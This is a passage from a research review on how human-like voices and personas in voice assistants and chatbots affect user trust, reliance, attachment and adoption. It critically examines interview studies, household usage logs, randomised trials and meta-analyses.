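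The way an assistant words its doubt also affects how much people rely on it. Zhou and colleagues cite a medical experiment by Kim and others in which people relied less on uncertain answers phrased in the first person than on uncertain answers without a pronoun, so saying "I" may sometimes reduce reliance. In *Rel-A.I.*, when an agent used moderately confident phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's…", people relied on 52% of its answers if it was usually certain and 57% if it was usually doubtful. People seem to compare a phrase with what the agent normally says, so an assistant's doubts are more noticeable if it does not express them constantly.

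Another approach is to give people reasons along with the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed 125 people written answers, half of them wrong, to hard science and mathematics problems and paid a bonus for judging the answers correctly. The figures for wrong answers are approximate, calculated from the published rates.

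| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 54% |
| An argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 54% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

A one-sided argument made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Showing arguments for and against was the only addition that clearly raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, so Palod and colleagues recommend it. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and a gap of 7 points could easily be due to chance. People who saw the model's full reasoning also made as many correct judgements overall (60.4%) as those who saw arguments for and against. The experiment didn't vary social cues, and smart speaker owners would find it tedious to hear both sides of every question.

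Designers can also have an assistant apologise after an error. Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues found that an apology rebuilt trust best when it expressed regret and explained what had happened. The explanation can help users judge whether the error will recur. Regret alone doesn't help them do this, so if it restores their trust in an assistant that is no more accurate than before, they will accept more of its mistakes.

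## What owners say and do over weeks and months

Most of the experiments on trust and advice lasted an hour or less. Owners live with an assistant for months or years, long enough to grow fond of it, learn what it gets wrong or stop using it for anything except timers. To study this, researchers interview owners, read their reviews or follow households through diaries and usage logs. These studies usually have small samples, and few compare a more human assistant with a less human one. But they show how owners explain their own trust and what happens once the novelty wears off.

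### Blaming Amazon instead of Alexa

*She's not listening they are* (Hertog and Fetterolf, 2023) describes interviews with 16 American Alexa users, all childless and in their twenties or thirties. All 16 worried about what happened to their personal data, and many were certain that Amazon was collecting it. Yet all had found some way to trust the device, at least to a limited extent.

They managed this partly by thinking of Alexa as someone separate from Amazon, a sort of secretary. They also regarded the loss of their data as inevitable, and set limits such as keeping the device out of certain rooms or switching it off during certain conversations. Wadham College's *"It's not her fault!" Trusting Alexa, Not Amazon* (2022) quotes one of the same interviewees, whose household hates Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, but doesn't hold this against Alexa. Participants who talked about eavesdropping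 often said that "they", meaning Amazon, were listening through her.

Hertog and Fetterolf suggest that giving Alexa her own identity lets people trust "her" while distrusting the company. The interviews are good evidence that owners draw this distinction, but not that Alexa's human-likeness makes it possible. Many participants thought their smartphones already exposed them to similar risks, and people keep using phones without thinking of them as secretaries. Participants might have kept Alexa simply because they were resigned to those risks. Interviews with owners of a speaker that has no human name or persona would help separate the two explanations.

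After interviewing 31 users of Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant, Fakhimi, Garry and Biggemann also conclude in *The Effects of Anthropomorphised Virtual Conversational Assistants on Consumer Engagement and Trust* that anthropomorphism is important to how trust develops. Interviewees can describe how their trust grew, but they may not know what caused it. If Nass and Moon are right that people respond to social cues without thinking, owners cannot report the effect, and they may come up with some of their reasons during the interview.

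### Which human traits people want

Wagner and Schramm-Klein asked 20 people which human traits they would like a voice assistant to have. Eleven were regular users and nine had hardly used one. Many liked a soft, human voice, and one appreciated small imperfections and pauses that imitate breathing. Some also valued courtesy, such as an apology when the assistant fails to understand. But most did not want the assistant to have emotions, which they thought belonged to people, and they preferred it to look like a machine. Most cared more about how well it worked than about its personality.

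One interviewee said that human traits create trust, so they could tell the assistant everything without the data ending up anywhere. Such trust could be unwarranted, because a friendly manner does not affect where the recordings go. Yet the same person was reluctant to recommend voice assistants because of data protection concerns.

Wagner and Schramm-Klein conclude that well-chosen human traits would make people more willing to use assistants. Stated preferences are weak evidence for this, since people may like a trait without using the product more because of it. Almost half of the interviewees gave the assistant no tasks that involved private data. The researchers suggest that more human-like behaviour might change this, but they did not test it. *What Are You?* (Wagner and Schramm-Klein, 2022) reports on the same 20 interviews, so it adds no independent support.

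Interviewees in France were less keen on human voices. For *Voice app (Google Action and Alexa Skill)*, Kusz and Lemoine (2023) had 15 people try five companies' voice apps and talk about them. The apps with a slightly robotic voice were more popular, and some people said they would trust a perfectly human voice less. One liked a robotic voice because it reminded them that they were talking to a machine. Another said that if they mistook an assistant for a human and then found out it was a robot, "frankly I wouldn't trust it".

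That last complaint is about being deceived, not about finding a voice eerie, and a company could address it by having the assistant introduce itself as a machine. The five apps also differed in brand, pace, pitch and the gender of the voice, so realism may not explain which ones people preferred. The Otto experiment, in which every voice read the same script, is better evidence about the effect of realism, and its viewers showed no preference for robotic voices.

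The two sets of interviews also disagree less than they seem to. One of Wagner and Schramm-Klein's participants who preferred a human voice said it did not always have to sound exactly like a person.

### Jokes and disappointment

Luger and Sellen (2016), in *Like Having a Really Bad PA*, interviewed 14 regular users, mostly of Siri, in the winter of 2014–15. All but one had started by playing with the assistant, for example by asking for jokes or looking for funny replies its writers had hidden. Play helped people learn what to say, but it made the assistant seem cleverer than it was. One woman found that Siri "nailed the jokes" but did not understand her other requests.

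After an important task had failed between two and six times, most people used the assistant only for simple jobs, such as setting reminders. Many would not let it make a phone call in case it rang the wrong person, and all of them checked the screen when a task was complicated. Once it had set enough alarms correctly, though, they trusted its spoken confirmation unless the alarm was important. These owners adjusted how much they relied on the assistant to match its record, as the advice experiments suggest people do when they can see which answers are right.

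Users with less technical knowledge tended to expect more of the assistant, describe it in more human terms and become more frustrated when it failed. Luger and Sellen argue that the assistant's humour raised expectations it could not meet, which supports the theory of disappointed expectation. But limited technical knowledge could lead people both to humanise Siri and to expect too much of it, without one causing the other.

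Much of the disappointment also came simply from misheard words, which were the most common complaint. Four of the five women said the assistant could not reliably recognise their voice. The most forgiving users were those with a clear need for the assistant. One man bought an iPhone to find out whether Siri could help his clients, who had physical and mental health problems, and he kept trying when it failed.

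### What calling Alexa "she" shows

Calling Alexa "she" is the most familiar sign of anthropomorphism, though an ambiguous one. In a 2017 study of customer reviews of the Amazon Echo, Amanda Purington and colleagues found that more than half of the reviewers used the name Alexa, but most called the device "it". Owners may use the name out of habit, since saying it also activates the device.

Luger and Sellen found that some Siri users called it "he" or "she", but nobody who used Google Now did so or described it in human terms. Google Now, an earlier Google product, had no human name and little personality. Only five of the interviewees used it, but the difference suggests that people may call Alexa "she" partly because Amazon gave it a woman's name and voice.

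Pronouns can also change with the topic. Hertog and Fetterolf's interviewees tended to say "she" when they spoke well of Alexa and "it" when they talked about Amazon. Someone who uses both in one conversation may be showing affection or choosing the word that suits the topic, such as "it" for a device when discussing microphones and data. The choice of pronoun probably doesn't express a settled belief about what Alexa is.

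Owners who describe assistants in human terms aren't always being affectionate. One of Luger and Sellen's interviewees compared Siri to "a bad boyfriend", and a participant quoted by Wadham College called Alexa "snooty". Counting every human description as a sign of trust would misclassify both comments.

Even after taking technical problems into account, Purington and colleagues found that reviewers who personified the Echo more were also more satisfied with it. Reviews are useful because nobody has prompted the writers to think about human-likeness. But satisfied customers may simply write more warmly. People with strong opinions are also more likely to post a review, and most reviews describe a single moment, often soon after the purchase.

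Reviewers who mentioned living with other people were more likely to personify the Echo than those who mentioned living alone. This fits poorly with the three-factor theory, which predicts that lonely people will humanise an assistant more. But people who live alone are not necessarily lonely, and a family that talks about the device every day has more reason to treat it as a character.

All of Wagner and Schramm-Klein's interviewees knew they were talking to a machine. In *"Phantom Friend" or "Just a Box with Information"*, Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar (2019) put Echo Dots in the homes of older people to find out what kind of thing they thought the assistant was. The two phrases in the title show how much their descriptions could differ.

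Children may mean it more literally when they describe a voice assistant in human terms. In *He Is Just Like Me*, Garg and Sengupta (2020) studied 18 families who used Google Home and found that younger children tended to give it human characteristics. Children also made small talk and had emotional conversations with it, while adults mostly used it to play music and automate tasks.

Calling Alexa "she" is therefore poor evidence that an adult trusts it or believes it has a mind. Researchers could test this better by having owners describe a recent success and a recent privacy worry, noting the pronouns they use for each, and asking separately how much they trust the assistant and whether they believe it has a mind.

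### Nine families and their failed requests

Mavrina, Szczuka and colleagues (2022), in *Alexa, You're Really Stupid*, gave Echo Dots to German families who had never owned a voice assistant and analysed five weeks of logs from nine of the families. Each family made between 166 and 1,087 requests. For every 100 requests, they solved about two problems and gave up on another 11. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Alexa, Let's Work on Your Communication Skills* describes an earlier study in which all ten families had such problems.

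In one case, two children asked Alexa which animal was the most agile. The software confused the German word for "most agile" with the words for "most venomous", "longest" and "most beloved", so the children heard about box jellyfish and blue whales. They gave up after Alexa replied "I like seahorses", which gave it some personality but didn't answer their question.

Families who abandoned more requests were less satisfied with Alexa at the end, but the number of problems they solved made no significant difference. Mavrina and colleagues report a coefficient of −0.309. If this is in raw units, as the other figures suggest, each extra abandoned request per 100 went with about 0.3 points less satisfaction on a five-point scale. With only nine families, one unusual household could change this result. The analysis did not include human-likeness, so it cannot show whether people mind failures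 more when an assistant seems human.

When something went wrong, the adults were more inclined to blame bad programming (3.4 out of 5) than an error by the assistant (2.6) or by themselves (2.4). The American owners similarly tended to blame Amazon instead of Alexa. The ratings also suggest that the parents thought of errors as the programmers' doing, even if they spoke to the device as if it were responsible.

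What people said about their own behaviour did not always match the logs. There was no detectable relation between how often families said they rephrased a failed request and how often they actually did. The sample is too small to prove much, but the result is a reason to check interviews against behaviour where possible.

Logs also have gaps. They did not record what family members said to each other, and no log can show the requests people decided not to make. The interviewees who would not let Siri make phone calls would have had no failed calls in their logs, which could be mistaken for evidence that calling worked well.

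The families' behaviour changed even within five weeks. Children and adults became about half as likely to respond to a problem by simply repeating the request, presumably because they had learned that this seldom worked. Adults rephrased requests an average of 16 times per family in the first part of the study and 5 times in the second. This drop may be because Alexa misunderstood them less often or because they talked to it less.

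### From kind friend to thing

People may well talk to an assistant less as the weeks go by. Cho, Lee and Lee (2019), in *Once a kind friend is now a thing*, followed eight households with a new Amazon Echo for 12 weeks, using diaries, surveys and interviews. According to Mavrina and colleagues' summary, people began with vague and mostly mistaken ideas of what Alexa could do, explored it, were disappointed and lowered their expectations. Most ended up using it only for simple functions, and in extreme cases people abandoned it.

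The title suggests that owners came to see the Echo as less human, but the study cannot show how much of this was due to its human-likeness, because everyone in the study had an Echo and there was nothing to compare it with. Owners might have lost interest just as quickly in a speaker with a plain mechanical voice.

Wagner and Schramm-Klein report that people humanised their assistants more when the assistants were a bigger part of everyday life. But in Seymour and Van Kleek's survey, how long people had owned an assistant was unrelated to how human-like they found it.

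These results can all be true. Cho and colleagues followed the same people over time, including those who lost interest, while the other two studies compared different people at one point in time. Some owners may also grow attached to an assistant while others stop noticing it, a difference that averages can hide. *Advancing Human-Object Relationship Theory*, a 2025 study based on interviews with 20 users, supports this possibility by identifying distinct types of relationship between people and their assistants. It also found that users valued the assistants for being useful and efficient.

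The effect of human-likeness probably fades for many owners of older assistants, because they learn what the product can do and no longer need to judge it by its voice. Testing this would require a household study that follows owners of a human-sounding assistant and owners of a mechanical-sounding one, and no study has done so.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT's voices

ChatGPT can hold long spoken conversations in an expressive voice, so it is closer to newer home assistants than the Alexa of 2019 was. In March 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of ChatGPT's effects on users.

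In one of them, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 981 people. They asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks and assigned each person to one of three versions:

- text only
- a neutral voice, with a more formal and reserved manner
- an engaging voice, with a livelier and more expressive manner

They also assigned people to talk about personal matters, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, how much people socialised, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control or interferes with daily life.

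On average, people used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day, barely more than the minimum. Those with a voice version at first seemed less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. This advantage shrank among heavy users, especially those with the neutral voice.

In every version, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more, rather than becoming lonely from talking to it. For the same reason, it is hard to interpret why the advantage of the voice versions shrank with heavier use.

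The comparison between the engaging and neutral voices is the most relevant to human-likeness, and the engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes. If a livelier manner quickly made people dependent, some sign of it should have appeared in the trial. However, five minutes a day is little exposure. Both voices also sounded human, so we can learn little from the trial about the difference between a human voice and a robotic one.

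People who trusted the chatbot more also tended to become more emotionally dependent on it. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis and does not show that trust caused the dependence. The trial did not test whether people acted on wrong answers, so it provides evidence about engagement and well-being but not about overreliance.

For the other study, Jason Phang and colleagues used software to look for signs of emotion in more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of people had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Among heavy users of the voice mode, those who had these conversations most often were more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend. An average across 981 people could easily hide effects on a group this small.

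Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues tested more directly whether the appeal of a friendly manner fades. In randomised trials with 3,532 people, reported in 2025, they varied how strongly a chatbot tried to build a relationship with its user. Over a month, the relationship-seeking versions lost some of their immediate appeal, but users showed growing signs of attachment to them. People may therefore enjoy a human-like manner less over time and still find it harder to give up, which a questionnaire only about how much they liked the assistant would not detect.

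### Homes that switch to a new assistant

Independent evidence about households that have switched to Alexa+ or Gemini for Home is hard to find. Amazon reports that people talk to the new Alexa more, but the increase may not last, since the households that Cho and colleagues studied also explored at first and then lost interest. The decline may be smaller this time because the new assistants can do more.

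An assistant that can hold a conversation also makes usage logs harder to interpret. One question about dinner may lead to ten spoken turns, so the number of exchanges can rise even if people turn to the assistant no more often. Researchers would do better to count the days people use it and the kinds of task they give it, especially tasks that involve money or private data.

Owners of Alexa+ might rate it as more human or more reliable because they have heard that it is new. Some of Luger and Sellen's interviewees thought voice recognition had improved after a software update but were not sure whether they had imagined it.

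Google has not yet retired Assistant on its speakers, so researchers have a limited time to study the change as it happens. They could recruit households with the old assistant, invite a random half to switch, and follow both groups for several months with questionnaires and logs. If participants also asked some questions with known answers, researchers could test whether owners of the more conversational assistant accept more of its mistakes, and whether they become more careful with experience.

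## Meta-analyses: what the pooled studies show

Many studies of human-likeness are too small to detect a modest effect. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average, which chance affects much less. In the main meta-analyses, people who see a robot, chatbot or voice assistant as more human-like are also more willing to use it. The evidence on trust is much less consistent, and few of the pooled studies isolate the effect of a voice.

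### How pooling works

In a meta-analysis, researchers collect all the studies they can find on a question, convert the results into the same statistic and average them, usually giving larger studies more weight. Suppose the correlations between human-likeness and trust are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 in three surveys of 100, 200 and 700 people. The simple average is 0.33, but the average weighted by sample size is 0.20, because the largest survey had the weakest correlation.

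Some researchers correct for unreliable questionnaires, because random errors in people's answers weaken correlations. They divide the correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. If both scales have a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.80, a correlation of 0.20 becomes 0.25.

Neither step removes an error that all the studies share. If fondness for the product or overlapping questions inflate the correlation in 50 surveys, the pooled estimate will be precise but still too high.

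An average can also hide large differences between studies, called heterogeneity. Researchers often report heterogeneity as I², the share of the variation between results that sampling error can't explain. To explain these differences, they look for moderators, such as the type of agent or the task.

### Service robots and a few chatbots

Blut, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision*, combined 71 studies of robots, chatbots and other AI that serve customers, with 108 separate samples and 11,053 participants. The table gives some of the pooled correlations with perceived human-likeness. The last column shows the range that should contain the middle 80% of true correlations across different settings. Asterisks mark correlations that were not statistically significant.

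| Human-likeness and… | Samples | Correlation | Range across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 26 | 0.54 | 0.28 to 0.80 |
| Likeability | 27 | 0.53 | 0.35 to 0.72 |
| Intention to use | 30 | 0.35 | 0.23 to 0.48 |
| Usefulness | 27 | 0.32 | 0.11 to 0.53 |
| Perceived safety | 22 | 0.31 | 0.01 to 0.61 |
| Trust | 24 | 0.19 | −0.40 to 0.78 |
| Rapport | 27 | −0.07* | −0.69 to 0.55 |

The link with intention is fairly consistent, with an I² of about 34%. For trust, I² is about 94%, and results vary so widely that a new study could plausibly find a strong positive link, a moderate negative one or none. The average of 0.19 is therefore a poor predictor for any particular product.

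The average also depends heavily on how the researchers weighted the studies. The simple average for trust was 0.35, but weighting by sample size halved it to 0.17, and correcting for unreliability then raised it to 0.19. A few results were far below the rest, and some of the lowest must have come from large samples. Those samples may have involved unusual robots, in which case 0.19 is too low for ordinary ones, or they may have come from better studies, in which case 0.35 is too high.

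An older meta-analysis by Peter Hancock and others, which Blut and colleagues cite, found a weak and statistically non-significant link between robots' human-likeness and people's trust in them. It pooled only 21 samples, so it could easily have missed a modest link.

Blut and colleagues conclude that human-likeness has a strong positive effect on the intention to use a robot, but their evidence is a pooled correlation, which does not establish an effect. They also tested several ways human-likeness might lead to use, such as through perceived intelligence, usefulness or satisfaction. They left trust out of these models, so the synthesis does not test whether human-likeness encourages use by increasing trust.

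### Chatbots and voice assistants

Blut, Wünderlich and Brock (2024) report in *Facilitating retail customers’ use of AI-based virtual assistants* that only 11 of those 108 samples concerned virtual assistants. They pooled 2,766 correlations for the new meta-analysis, from 244 samples of people who used chatbots or voice assistants.

| | Correlation with intention to use | Correlation with use |
|---|---|---|
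| Perceived human-likeness | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Trust | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Usefulness | 0.63 | 0.48 |

In this meta-analysis, human-likeness and trust predict use about equally well. But when the researchers put the pooled correlations into a structural equation model, human-likeness had a larger effect than trust. Multiplying and adding the published path coefficients gives a total effect on use of about 0.11 for human-likeness, 0.05 for trust, and 0.21 for good value for money, the strongest driver.

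Trust's low ranking doesn't mean companies can ignore it. In this model, trust affects use only through usefulness and intention, and its total effect is small partly because the model attributes much of the overlap between trust and usefulness to usefulness. The researchers also classified trust as a characteristic of the customer, alongside habit and competence. Their model has no path from human-likeness to trust, so it can't show whether people trust a more human-like assistant more.

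The model's most surprising result is that it links human-likeness to more discomfort, anxiety and other negative emotions. The path coefficient is 0.42, which would make human-likeness the strongest source of these feelings. Negative emotions reduce use, with a coefficient of −0.25. The indirect effect of human-likeness on use through negative emotions is therefore about −0.11, nearly as large as its positive direct effect of 0.13.

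But the plain correlation between human-likeness and negative emotions is only 0.05. The path coefficient is much larger because the model holds value for money, customer support and other factors constant. People who find an assistant human-like probably also tend to rate it well on these, which would reduce their negative emotions and hide the link. If so, the result depends on many other estimates being right.

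The 0.05 average is also doubtful. It comes from 16 samples with a total of 464,143 people, an average of about 29,000 per sample, while most of the synthesis's other averages come from samples of a few hundred. At least one of the 16 samples must have been very large, and it would dominate an average weighted by sample size. The claim that human-likeness upsets people therefore needs better evidence.

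#### Does a voice change the links?

Blut and colleagues also found that the link between human-likeness and ease of use was weaker for voice assistants than for text assistants, by 0.63. This is hard to believe, because the average correlation across both kinds was only 0.37. If the correlation for text assistants were close to that average, voice assistants would seem harder to use the more human-like they were. The estimate comes from a regression with nine moderators and only 34 results, which is too few to separate the moderators' effects.

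The synthesis found no significant difference between voice and text in how human-likeness was linked to usefulness, positive emotions or negative emotions. It could not test this difference for 12 of the 48 links in its model. Although it includes voice assistants, it provides little reliable evidence about what is special about them.

### Trust and the intention to use

*Painting A Holistic Picture of Trust in and Adoption of Conversational Agents*, by Anton, Oesterreich and colleagues, pooled 155 correlations from 45 studies with 13,786 observations. The literature search took place in February 2021, so the results describe the older generation of assistants. Trust correlated 0.48 with the intention to use an agent and 0.61 with its perceived usefulness.

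The first figure, 0.48, is close to the 0.53 in the retail synthesis. Anton and colleagues did not correct for unreliable questionnaires. If both scales had a reliability of 0.90, the correction would raise their figure to 0.53. But the two syntheses may share some studies, so their results may not be fully independent.

In their path model, trust affected intention through usefulness (0.44 × 0.44 = 0.19). The direct path from trust to intention was 0.13 and not statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that usefulness accounts for the whole link. Pitardi and Marriott's survey also found no direct path, but in that study users' attitude accounted for the link.

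The conclusion is too firm for the evidence. Calculated from the published statistics, the 95% confidence interval for the direct path runs from about −0.21 to 0.47. The direct path could therefore be zero, but it could also be more than twice as strong as the path through usefulness. Only 12 of the 45 studies measured both trust and intention.

Results also varied widely across studies, with an I² of 88% for trust and intention. Anton and colleagues suggest that trust matters more when the stakes are higher, as in insurance, but they had too few studies to test this.

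Their model does not include human-likeness, and they recommend that later syntheses include it. They also cite evidence that human-like features help build trust when a system stands in for a person but not when it replaces a machine. A smart speaker replaces a kitchen timer and a light switch, but it stands in for a shop assistant when it recommends a product. If this distinction is right, the same voice might affect trust in some requests and not in others.

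### What happens when designers change the cue

To find out what would happen if a company changed its assistant, researchers have to pool experiments rather than correlations between questionnaire scores. *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (Klein, 2025) combined 800 results from 142 papers in which experimenters made text chatbots more or less human-like. The 41,642 participants responded slightly better to the more human-like versions, with a standardised mean difference of 0.36 (confidence interval 0.27 to 0.44). With a difference of that size, about 64% of people who used a more human-like chatbot would respond more favourably than the average person who used a less human-like one.

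The average of 0.36 covers attitudes, perceptions, feelings, rapport, trust and behaviour, so it does not estimate the effect on trust alone. In the experiments on the travel assistant Otto and on warm and competent chatbots, some cues changed how human the agent seemed without changing trust. If that pattern is common, the effect on trust would be smaller than 0.36. The average also combines many different cues. Xu et al. (2023) raise a similar problem for robots, where researchers had not systematically compared the effects of individual cues, such as human and synthetic voices.

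*A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) pooled 187 results from 78 studies with around 6,000 participants. Human-like design in robots had a medium-sized benefit overall, but it did not improve perceived safety, empathy or how well people performed a task with the robot. It helped consistently with social robots but not in other fields.

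The result for task performance is important because, of these outcomes, performance is the closest to a measure of how well people use a machine. People may like a human-like robot more and still get no more done with it. Unchanged performance does not show that they relied on the robot too much, since it can have many causes.

### Comparing machines with people

Another group of syntheses compares automated agents with human employees. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) describe automated agents as hybrids that people experience as both human-like and machine-like. Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Agent‐Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, updated that dataset and analysed 1,191 effect sizes. Customers generally saw automated agents as less human-like, less warm and less competent than human employees.

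Miederer and colleagues compared two models of how perceptions of human-likeness, warmth and competence are related. In one, customers see a machine as less human-like and therefore as less warm and competent. In the other, replacing a person with a machine affects each perception separately. The second model had more support, which suggests that an agent can seem warm and competent without seeming human.

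This fits the chatbot experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, where telling a chatbot to be competent made it seem much more competent but not significantly more human. However, replacing a human employee with a machine changes many things at once, so an experiment that changes only the voice is a better test of whether seeming human makes an assistant seem warmer. Miederer and colleagues also call their evidence initial.

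The disadvantage of automated agents was mostly smaller for tasks that could go wrong, such as financial advice, and for tasks that could hurt the customer's self-esteem. In private tutoring, for example, a student may feel judged by a human teacher after a wrong answer. When self-esteem was at risk, customers did not see machines as less competent than humans.

The disadvantage was mostly larger when other people were present, such as at a hotel check-in desk. Miederer and colleagues expected this because customers find it harder to deal with an unfamiliar machine in front of others, then blame the machine when the interaction goes badly. Smart speakers often sit in shared rooms, so an owner might judge the same failed request more harshly in front of guests. The synthesis did not test this with voice assistants.

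Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 effect sizes on whether people accept AI in place of a person and found a small, decreasing reluctance. They list anthropomorphism among the characteristics that influence acceptance, along with the AI's capability, role and scope of expertise.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* found notable differences between human-agent and human-human interactions in people's prosocial and moral responses and in how they saw their partner. This counts against a strong version of the theory that computers are social actors, in which people respond to machines exactly as they do to one another, but it doesn't contradict the weaker claim that people apply some social rules to machines.

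### The results side by side

| What the studies compare | Synthesis | Agents | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who see an agent as more or less human | Blut and colleagues (2021) | Mostly robots | Correlation of 0.19 with trust and 0.35 with intention |
| People who see an agent as more or less human | Blut and colleagues (2024) | Chatbots and voice assistants | Correlation of 0.50 with intention and 0.36 with use |
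| People who trust an agent more or less | Anton and colleagues | Conversational agents | Correlation of 0.48 with intention |
| More and less human-like designs | Klein | Text chatbots | Difference of 0.36 across all responses |
| More and less human-like designs | Roesler and colleagues | Robots | Medium benefit overall, none for safety, empathy or task performance |
| Machines and human employees | Miederer and colleagues | Robots and digital agents | Lower ratings for machines, depending on the task |

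The correlations and standardised differences are on different scales. With two groups of equal size, Klein's difference of 0.36 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18, well below the correlations of 0.35 and 0.50 for intention.

Even unbiased surveys would show a larger effect of human-likeness than studies of individual cues, because a single cue only partly determines how human something seems. In the 2021 synthesis, a robot's voice correlated 0.33 with how human the robot seemed. If the correlation of 0.50 between human-likeness and intention were entirely causal, a cue of that strength would have an expected effect on intention of 0.33 × 0.50 = 0.17, close to Klein's 0.18. This is only a rough check because the outcomes differ, but it shows that the gap alone is not evidence that surveys exaggerate the effect.

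The results disagree more clearly on perceived safety. People who saw a robot as more human-like also felt safer with it (a correlation of 0.31), but making robots more human-like did not make people feel safer. People who are comfortable with a robot may come to see it as more human. The robot experiments could also have missed a small benefit if few of them measured safety.

The two kinds of evidence also lead to different advice. Blut and colleagues recommend that retailers emphasise human-like attributes, for instance by giving a chatbot a human name. Miederer and colleagues say that companies may not need costly human-like features and can make agents warmer and more competent instead. Neither recommendation is based on pooled experiments that varied human-like cues. Klein's synthesis supports modest use of such cues in chatbots to improve users' responses.

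### Why the averages differ

Newer studies tend to find stronger links. In the 2021 synthesis, the correlation between human-likeness and intention rose by about 0.06 with each year of publication, after controlling for other moderators. It was also higher for agents without a body (0.38) than for physical robots (0.30), though this difference disappeared with the same controls. Publication date and agent type could together explain why the synthesis of virtual assistants found a correlation of 0.50.

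The reason the link would grow stronger is less clear. Technology may have improved, making a human-like manner a better sign of a capable product. Research methods may also have changed. Studies in marketing journals reported stronger links than those in human-robot interaction journals (0.39 against 0.32), so more marketing surveys could raise the average even if customers had not changed.

The apparent effect of gender is similarly uncertain. Human-likeness was more closely linked to intention for robots with female features (0.52) than for other robots (0.31), but the higher figure comes from only five samples with 407 people in total. A real difference could matter for voice assistants, since most of them began with a woman's voice.

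Blut and colleagues also recommend human-like robots for important services such as selling tickets, where the correlation was 0.43, compared with 0.30 for less important services. When they analysed ten moderators together, this difference fell to 0.01, so their fuller analysis does not support the comparison behind the recommendation. That analysis included only 30 results, so the differences that remained are also tentative.

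Culture may explain some of the variation in trust. *Bridging the trust gap*, a synthesis of chatbot studies, found a stronger link between anthropomorphism and trust in Eastern cultures than in Western ones, and a weaker link where individualism was higher, so an average from one mix of countries may not hold for another. Countries also differ in which products people use and how researchers translate the questions, and the Partner Modelling Questionnaire showed how much translation can matter.

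### Could missing studies change the results?

Researchers are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect, which can make a pooled effect too large. One check is the fail-safe N, the number of unpublished studies finding no effect that would make the pooled result barely significant. By a common rule, it should be more than five times the number of pooled results, plus ten.

In the 2021 synthesis, the link between human-likeness and intention easily passed the fail-safe N test, with a value of 2,083 against a minimum of 160. The link between human-likeness and trust failed, with 23 against a minimum of 130, which is another reason not to rely on the 0.19 estimate. In the 2024 synthesis, 64 of 65 results passed, and the exception was the correlation between human-likeness and negative emotions.

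Passing this test is not very reassuring. It assumes that the missing studies found no effect on average, although some may have found that human-likeness did harm. It also checks only whether the true average could be zero, so a correlation of 0.50 could pass easily when the true figure is 0.30.

The 2021 synthesis provides some better evidence against publication bias. Its unpublished results showed a stronger link between human-likeness and intention (0.57) than its published ones (0.31), and one would expect the opposite if researchers were hiding disappointing findings. But only six results were unpublished. Klein and Anton and colleagues both searched for unpublished studies, which helps, but they may not have found them all.

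### From robots and chatbots to voice assistants

These meta-analyses are reasonable evidence that owners who see a voice assistant as human-like tend to be more willing to use it. The link appears for both robots and virtual assistants and is fairly consistent in the 2021 data. A company can't infer from this link that a more human voice will attract more users.

The best available guess is that voice has a small average effect on trust. In the 2021 synthesis, a robot's voice correlated 0.33 with human-likeness, and human-likeness correlated 0.19 with trust. If both links were causal and voice affected trust only through human-likeness, its effect on trust would be 0.33 × 0.19 = 0.06, or about 0.13 standard deviations. A researcher would need roughly 1,000 people for each voice to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

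In the Otto experiment, the voice accounted for 0.4% of the variation in human trust, which also corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because chance alone would have produced a figure almost as large. The correlation with trust varied widely between studies, so the effect could be much larger for some products, or negative.

The syntheses provide even less evidence about what people do. The 2021 synthesis and the trust model by Anton and colleagues both include the intention to use an agent, but not actual use. In the 2024 synthesis, 45 samples tested the link between human-likeness and intention, but only 15 tested its link with use, and adoption researchers often measure use by asking people about it. Intention and use correlated at 0.52, so they shared only 27% of their variation.

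Klein counted behaviour as one of six kinds of response, and Roesler and colleagues included task performance. But an average across behaviours can't show whether people followed more wrong answers. Researchers would need to pool overreliance rates to find that out, and too few experiments have reported them for any kind of voice assistant.

The pooled studies are also limited because they predate Alexa+ and Gemini for Home. Anton and colleagues finished their search in early 2021, and the search for the retail synthesis ended in June 2023. The retail synthesis hints at how people may respond to more capable assistants, since it linked human-likeness more strongly to negative emotions for assistants that could learn and solve problems than for simple scripted ones. This finding rests on the same 16 samples as the doubtful correlation of 0.05, so it needs testing in new experiments before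 it could justify making assistants sound less human.
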